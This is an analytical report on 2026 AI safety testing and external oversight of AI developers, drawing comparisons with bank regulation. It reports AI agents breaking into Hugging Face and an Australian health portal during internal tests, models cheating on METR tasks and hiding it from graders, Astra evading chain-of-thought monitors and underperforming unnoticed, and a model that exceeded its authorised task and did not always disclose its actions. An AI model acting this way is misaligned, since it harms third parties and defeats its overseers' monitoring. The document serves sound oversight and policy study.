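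The three models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real, but this did not make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models responding better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled experiment.

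Test conditions can make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's users. But the intrusion happened inside OpenAI's own testing, where the model ran without those protections, so a prediction about customers' use would not have covered it.

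### A score that depends on how cheating counts

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model with a time horizon of ten hours completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. But Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up.

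| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs. The middle estimate, which leaves out the cheating, has an interval that extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because, without the cheating runs, METR had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

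The right scoring method depends on the question. A company that wants to know how much honest work the model can do should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about what the model could achieve by breaking rules has reason to count some cheating as success. If a law imposed extra duties on models with a time horizon above 100 hours, the scoring method could determine whether Sol had to meet them. Even METR's usual method depends on detecting cheating, because any cheating it misses counts as success.

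METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well be right, but METR could not have reached it from its own measurement.

### Written reasoning as evidence

When a model's actions are ambiguous, investigators can read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Anthropic used this text to establish that Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real. OpenAI found that the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion had written openly about trying to conceal cheating from the system that graded them.

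Newer models may leave less of this evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's description of a "substantial decrease".

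OpenAI obtained most of these results by instructing Astra to evade the monitors, so the results show what the model can do when told to and are weaker evidence of what it does on ordinary tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in seemingly unrelated text, and therefore thinks the danger may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

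METR had warned in June that this combination would be hard to interpret. It found Sol's obvious faults somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported them and would probably notice worse ones too. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

The same doubt applies to the flag counts for Sol and Astra. If each model committed 81 serious violations in the simulated coding tasks, a monitor that caught 90% of Sol's and 42% of Astra's would produce 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. There is no evidence that detection fell this much, and actions such as using someone else's password leave traces whatever the model writes. But the developer cannot use flag counts to tell better behaviour from poorer detection unless it also measures how many violations its monitor misses.

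### How long it took to notice

The incidents of 2026 show how detection worked in practice. The table combines dates from OpenAI and Anthropic with dates from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages the Australian government released in November.

| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Affected organisation learned | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
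| Hugging Face (OpenAI models) | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | Detected the attack itself; learned of OpenAI's role on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic models) | Earliest in April | 23–24 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July | 30 July |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI agent) | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed on 10 September; staff saw the email on 11 September | 23–24 September |

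Hugging Face is the only affected organisation in the table known to have noticed an intrusion on its own. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, without knowing who was responsible. Anthropic began its own review only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Before publishing its findings, it reached two of the three organisations affected in its case, and neither had noticed anything.

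The Medicare portal holds statistics from Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, and wrote to the agency that runs the portal about a month later. It sent the message to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay, and that an investigation would also cover why the government's systems had missed the breach.

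These delays make a developer's list of known incidents an unreliable measure of safety. Going by their disclosures, neither company had identified a break-in at an outside organisation by 1 July 2026, although at least two had already happened. Either company could have published a safety report that day truthfully saying it knew of none.

OpenAI also had warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion. In May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. A day earlier, METR had cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal models as a good sign.

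A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity made an internal software service unavailable. OpenAI took the service offline, restricted what agents could do with it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. The company has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Like the bank examiners who recorded Bear Stearns' unreviewed models, people had found a problem but did not treat it as a reason to stop. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board or its significance. That account comes mainly from the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events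 of 7 to 13 July.

### Tests that did find problems

Tests can still stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. The model did not always disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

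Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. By holding it back, OpenAI gave up a commercially useful improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence and restraint. A test that measured only completed tasks would have favoured releasing the model.

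OpenAI's decision to scrap the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that internal tests can detect when a model has become worse and that a developer will sometimes act on the result. Repeated failures in a test prove that a model can misbehave, but a clean result leaves open whether the model fails in rare cases or recognized that it was being tested. Outsiders also cannot tell how bad the results were. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

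Public testers have also found problems. In July, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks and gave them live internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while trying to complete its task. The institute had specified which networks the models could attack but not how they could use the internet, and it thinks this omission may have contributed.

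The institute later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, this time with simulated targets. Astra attacked simulated maintainers of open-source software who were outside the scope of its task. The Next Web reported that Astra completed such attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use.

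OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks had ranked the two models the other way round, with about half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol. Both results can be correct. A hacking exercise encourages attacks more than an ordinary coding task does, and the British figures count completed attacks, so they depend on a model's skill as well as how often it tries. Astra may have attempted attacks no more often than Sol but succeeded more often. Someone who saw only one of the tests would have wrongly predicted the ranking in the other.

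### What would make a test predictive

VaR has many faults, but it makes a forecast that firms can check against the next day's trading. A safety test could also make a checkable forecast if the tester stated in advance how often a model would misbehave under specified conditions of use. For example, Astra's 34 flags imply a rate of about 43 to 88 serious flags per 100,000 similar tasks, at 95% confidence and assuming the tasks are independent. If the same monitor then raised 300 flags per 100,000 tasks in real use, the test would have failed to predict the model's behavior. A widely used AI system could handle enough tasks for this comparison within days.

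Such a backtest needs a monitor whose accuracy is known. A tester could hide 300 known violations among real records and count how many the monitor finds. If it finds all of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%, provided the hidden violations resemble real ones. The tester would have to repeat this check for each new model, because a model that writes less about its intentions may be harder to catch.

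The test should also use many different scenarios rather than repeat a few, and keep the same tools, instructions and safeguards as in real use. Some scenarios should be new to the developer, so that training cannot have prepared the model for them. Testers could compare how the model behaves in artificial scenarios with how it behaves on copies of real tasks. Similar results would make it less likely that the model was behaving well only because it recognised a test, though they would not rule this out.

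These forecasts would have to start before release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused all the incidents in the table during internal work, so a check just before launch would have come too late. A developer could first have its own staff use the model in a restricted environment, and allow wider use only if the model misbehaved no more often than forecast. Accurate forecasts for several models in a row would be evidence that the method works.

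This approach works best for minor violations, which happen often enough to count. Predicting them accurately for a year would be little evidence about a catastrophic act that a model might attempt only once, in circumstances that no test had included. A trading desk that sells insurance against a rare event can likewise pass every backtest until the event occurs.

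## Outside evaluators and supervision of AI companies

A developer that forecasts how often its own models will misbehave also picks the scenarios, counts the violations and decides what to publish. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outside researchers into their offices to check some of this work. The companies chose the researchers, negotiated their access and made the final decisions on how to respond to their findings.

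### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from each of the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tested the system that monitors the company's AI agents at OpenAI. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, according to a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

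METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI later told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published. The SEC had also relied on a fix at Bear Stearns that it never checked, though METR and Redwood at least told readers that OpenAI's fixes were unconfirmed.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, although they could in some earlier evaluations. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the summary leaves out a serious finding.

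The exercise is still good evidence for giving outside evaluators access, because OpenAI's own engineers had not closed these gaps. In an earlier exercise, which METR reported in March, one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and also found new vulnerabilities.

A list of flaws does not show how many remain, but two testers who work separately can estimate it:

estimated total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both

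Suppose tester A finds eight flaws and tester B finds six, with four in common. B found half of A's flaws, so B's six are probably about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about twelve. Together the two have found ten, so about two remain unfound. This estimate tends to be too low, because flaws that are easy for one tester to find are usually easy for the other.

Small teams also struggle with the volume of records. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents'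 output was often wrong or overconfident. An evaluator who uses an AI model to analyse the evidence has to trust that model, which may share blind spots with the models under investigation.

### The pledges of September and five conditions

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same and to give evaluators "employee-like access".

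Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent. A developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
- Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
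- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as security, privacy and trade secrets.
- The company must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding must survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

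The signatories, who all signed in a personal capacity, include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and people who work at METR, Transluce and SecureBio. These three organizations now evaluate AI companies and would benefit from better terms. Their interest does not make the conditions unreasonable, since most of the conditions address weaknesses that also appeared in banking.

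### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encourages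 its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

METR is the only evaluator with terms this generous. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

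SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's most contestable judgement is on this subject, that its latest model fell short of the CB-2 threshold for new weapons. SecureBio currently needs Anthropic's permission to publish, though Anthropic has said it will consider wider rights once the review is finished.

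Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. An evaluator can read the evidence confidentially and publish a reasoned conclusion. The public then has to trust the evaluator's judgement instead of the company's, which is an improvement as long as the evaluator is competent and independent of the company.

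### METR's November reports

Two reports METR published on 5 November show what deep access can add to an outside evaluation. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report, partly because the staff survey cited in that report had a small sample and coarse questions. For the first November report, METR could read benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal estimates of progress, and interview researchers.

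METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this, lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

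Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also said this work began well before the September pledge and is separate from it.

The redactions leave a reader who disagrees with METR about the speed-up with little to recalculate, whereas a rating agency's clients could at least download its model and test it. But METR's readers know that most of the best evidence is missing, so they can give the conclusion less weight. The public summary of the OpenAI pilot gave readers no basis for making that adjustment.

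On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

A bank whose capital falls below the legal minimum faces consequences that it cannot waive. METR's finding imposes no such consequences on Anthropic, which decides for itself whether its models have crossed the threshold. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

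### OpenAI's agreements of November

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued the company. The table combines details from Mother Jones with terms from the companies' announcements, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Access and duration |
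|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Samples of the model's versions, its work and the monitoring records from that run |
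| Transluce | What OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour miss | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", without further detail |

METR will decide what to look for within the run and access it has agreed on with OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The two have also agreed in outline on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

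All four can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information. Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI may remove evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its case. Goodfire's results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that looked to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work.

The sharpest dispute is about Apollo's contact with OpenAI's employees. Apollo may talk to staff OpenAI has approved. If other employees approach Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

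Such a rule protects OpenAI from having a misinformed remark published as fact. But New York Fed staff spoke anonymously when they told David Beim how examiners deferred to banks, and their employer would hardly have confirmed those remarks in writing. An employee who must go through management to reach an outside assessor will probably keep quiet about management's mistakes.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and objected that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. In banking, investigators found some of their best evidence in internal messages, including JPMorgan's emails about adjusting models to reduce its requirements.

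Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak knows how such access works because he had been the technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, but his dismissal means he is not a neutral witness. Mother Jones made similar criticisms and disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

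OpenAI responded that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. A spokeswoman told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The company said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for independent assessment.

Companies also reasonably fear leaks, because an evaluator who works at several developers could carry one company's methods to another, even by accident. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

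The agreements may well meet the terms of the accord, but they fall short of employee-like access. An assessor with a narrow question can often answer it with narrow access, and Apollo's question is important. But the pledge was meant to let outsiders discover problems that nobody had thought to ask them about. For example, filters were missing on Anthropic's contractor platforms, a problem the company had not considered in its February risk report.

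### Who pays and who opens the door

Unlike the rating agencies before 2008, METR takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The AI companies do give it access and free use of their models in the form of tokens.

Evaluators may have reason to avoid harsh reports even if the developer makes no threat, because they depend on it for access and sometimes for fees. Suppose an evaluator has a contract worth 2 million dollars a year and expects it to last five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points, the report would cost the evaluator 2 million dollars on average, or one year's fee. A charity that takes no fee would lose no income, but it would face the same 20-point increase in the risk of losing its access and the influence that comes with it.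 Without access, it could write only about public information.

A developer can also get lenient results by choosing among honest evaluators. Suppose the evidence is so ambiguous that each of four competent evaluators independently has an even chance of deciding that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that picks one at random gets an unfavourable result half the time. If it can learn all four evaluators' views before hiring one, it gets an unfavourable result only when all four think the model has crossed the threshold, which happens one time in sixteen.

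No evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic chose evaluators in this way. Anthropic gave METR its widest access five months after METR had publicly criticised Anthropic's February report, which suggests that the company was not simply looking for approval. But protection against such selection depends on the company's good conduct. A rule that every evaluator's conclusions must be published, or that someone else must choose the evaluator, would remove the opportunity for it.

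Evaluators can also depend on AI companies through other business between them. In September Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator, working through its AI business Faculty. Each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least 200 million dollars a year each, far more than the commitments METR had raised in half a year. Accenture also helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group for this purpose, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude. A partner with this much at stake would probably not qualify as independent under the open letter's first condition.

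In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. No equivalent law covers AI evaluators, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for paying them.

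Goodfire's case shows that the boundary between outside evaluators and AI companies is still unclear. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor's owners might still hesitate to offend a company that could one day buy them out for a large sum.

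### An industry body modelled on FINRA

None of these evaluators can order a developer to do anything. Several proposals would give that power to an institution created by law. In banking, checks failed because the checkers lacked information, depended on the firms, or did not use their powers. A new institution would have to reduce at least one of these problems without worsening the others.

| Proposal | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What it could order |
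|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body under government oversight | The law makes membership compulsory | Developers, through fees | Fines and suspension, subject to government review |
| Public examiners | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Whatever the law allows, including a halt |
| Licensed private auditors | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | Little beyond refusing a certificate |
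| System-wide supervision | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Limits that apply to all developers at once |

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has called for an industry body under government oversight, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A proposal in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, uses the same model. The law requires brokers to join such a body, pay its fees and follow its rules. FINRA examines them and can fine or expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals.

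A similar body for AI could pay industry salaries to hire people who can design the tests. It could run the same test on every developer's models and notice when several fail in the same way. No regulator had this kind of comparison across the large banks in 2006.

Independence is harder to secure in frontier AI because there are so few companies. FINRA has thousands of members, so losing any one of them would have little effect on its budget. If six developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would supply about 17% of its income. The developers would also be its main source of experts, and could favour rules that are easy for them to meet but hard for a new competitor. A fixed levy set by law and a board without industry members would reduce these problems, but the body would then resemble a public agency.

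FINRA's history also shows that compulsory membership and specialist staff may not lead to action. Between 2003 and 2005, its predecessor received credible warnings from at least five sources that certificates sold by Allen Stanford's brokerage might be fraudulent. According to a review that FINRA commissioned in 2009, examiners failed to pursue the warnings properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates fell within their authority. Investors lost billions of dollars.

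The Cato Institute has raised constitutional objections to this approach. American courts limit how much government power Congress can give to private bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set terms binding on the rest. In 1940 it upheld a scheme in which producers could only propose prices for a public commission to approve. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

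These rulings leave room for an AI industry body that writes standards and inspects developers while a public agency makes the final decisions. They make it hardest to give that body the power that would matter most in an emergency, the power to stop a training run or a release immediately. If the agency has to review that decision first, it needs staff who can judge the evidence within hours, so the industry body would add to the government's expertise but could not replace it.

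### Examiners who stay

Bank regulators keep permanent teams of examiners inside the largest banks. According to UA.News, Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to this practice. The two are similar mainly in that the outsiders have desks and laptops at the company. But a bank cannot choose its examiners, end their access or redact their reports to their own agency, and the agency can order the bank to make changes.

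If this model were applied to AI, public examiners would continuously supervise development inside each company, from training onwards. This supervision would have covered the internal work in which the 2026 break-ins happened. Examiners could also read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, because they can act on trade secrets while keeping them confidential.

This proposal is strongest on independence and formal power, but bank examiners had both and still came to defer to the firms. Having many examiners did not help much either. The OCC had about 65 on site at JPMorgan in 2012, compared with the six people METR has at Anthropic, and they still did not ask why a new model would halve the value at risk (VaR) of the office that was breaching its limit.

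Two measures address deference directly. One is to rotate inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors may not normally stay at the same American nuclear power plant for more than seven years. The other is to write down in advance which facts require action. Since 1991, American law has required bank regulators to take specified steps when a bank's capital ratio falls below set levels. The GAO found in 2011 that this had not prevented large losses to the deposit insurance fund, because capital falls only after a bank's problems are well advanced.

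For AI, the trigger would therefore have to be an early incident, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test environment that should have been closed. An examiner would then have to justify letting the work continue, rather than justify halting it. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access in May 2026, about two months before the Hugging Face attack. False alarms would burden the developer, however, and a company that expected them might look less hard for such incidents.

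American law keeps bank examination reports secret, so the public usually learns that examiners were too lenient only after a bank has failed. METR has no legal powers, but it can publish its disagreement with Anthropic. A supervisory agency could let independent researchers publish their disagreements with developers too, and have its own examiners decide which redactions the developer may make.

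### Licensed private auditors

Governments that lack their own experts could license private regulators. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market for these regulators in 2019. The government would set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators that can achieve them, and require each developer to hire one. The private certifiers in California's SB 813 are a related idea.

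Auditors can add information quickly, and competition may lead them to develop better tests. But they may also compete to be lenient with their clients, as the rating agencies could. Licensing auditors helps only if the government checks their work and withdraws the licenses of those who are too lenient. For rare catastrophes, the government may have no failures by which to judge the auditors.

The way auditors are hired can change what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment showing this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random,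 paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked at the same time, so it cannot show how much each change contributed.

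The method should transfer best to AI assessments that a second team can check by repeating them on the same model, such as a test of whether its filters block a set of dangerous requests. Repetition helps less with a judgement like Anthropic's on CB-2, where two honest experts can interpret the same evidence differently. Even then, assigning auditors from a central pool would keep the developer from picking an expert who agrees with it. The main practical obstacle is that few organisations can do this work, and most of them already have ties to a developer.

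### Buffers and early warning for the whole system

Supervising each company separately can miss a weakness they all share. After 2008, bank regulators added macroprudential rules, which aim to keep the whole financial system stable. A July 2026 proposal would apply this idea to AI through system-wide buffers and early warning.

The incidents of 2026 support the case for having someone monitor AI companies together. ITPro has linked misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to the same testing firm, Irregular. An examiner at just one of these developers would have seen a single mistake by a supplier, but someone who received reports from all three could have warned the others after the first incident, much as OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

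METR has shown that voluntary comparisons across developers are possible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored the models. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and a public one. The companies approved which private information could appear in the public report, and any of them could decline to take part next time. A public authority with a legal right to the same data would not depend on companies agreeing to take part.

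To give early warning of a crisis, regulators need to know what to measure. Bank regulators watch how fast lending grows relative to the economy, because rapid growth has preceded many past crises. AI has had no catastrophe from which anyone could learn what to watch. AI companies now report counts of incidents, but these depend on how hard each company looks, so a rise may reflect better detection rather than more incidents.

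Buffers are the less developed half of the idea. A bank's buffer is capital, which absorbs losses whatever their cause. For AI, a buffer might be a working backup system for every hospital or power company that relies on one developer's model. Another might be a fixed delay between a model's first internal use and its wide release, during which defenders repair the software flaws it can exploit. Each would limit only some kinds of harm. A backup system, for example, would keep a hospital running when a model fails but wouldn't stop a model from helping someone make a weapon.

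Someone must also be willing to impose a buffer while everything looks fine. Basel III lets national authorities require banks to hold extra capital of up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets during a lending boom. The Federal Reserve adopted this buffer in 2016 and left it at zero through the following years of growth.
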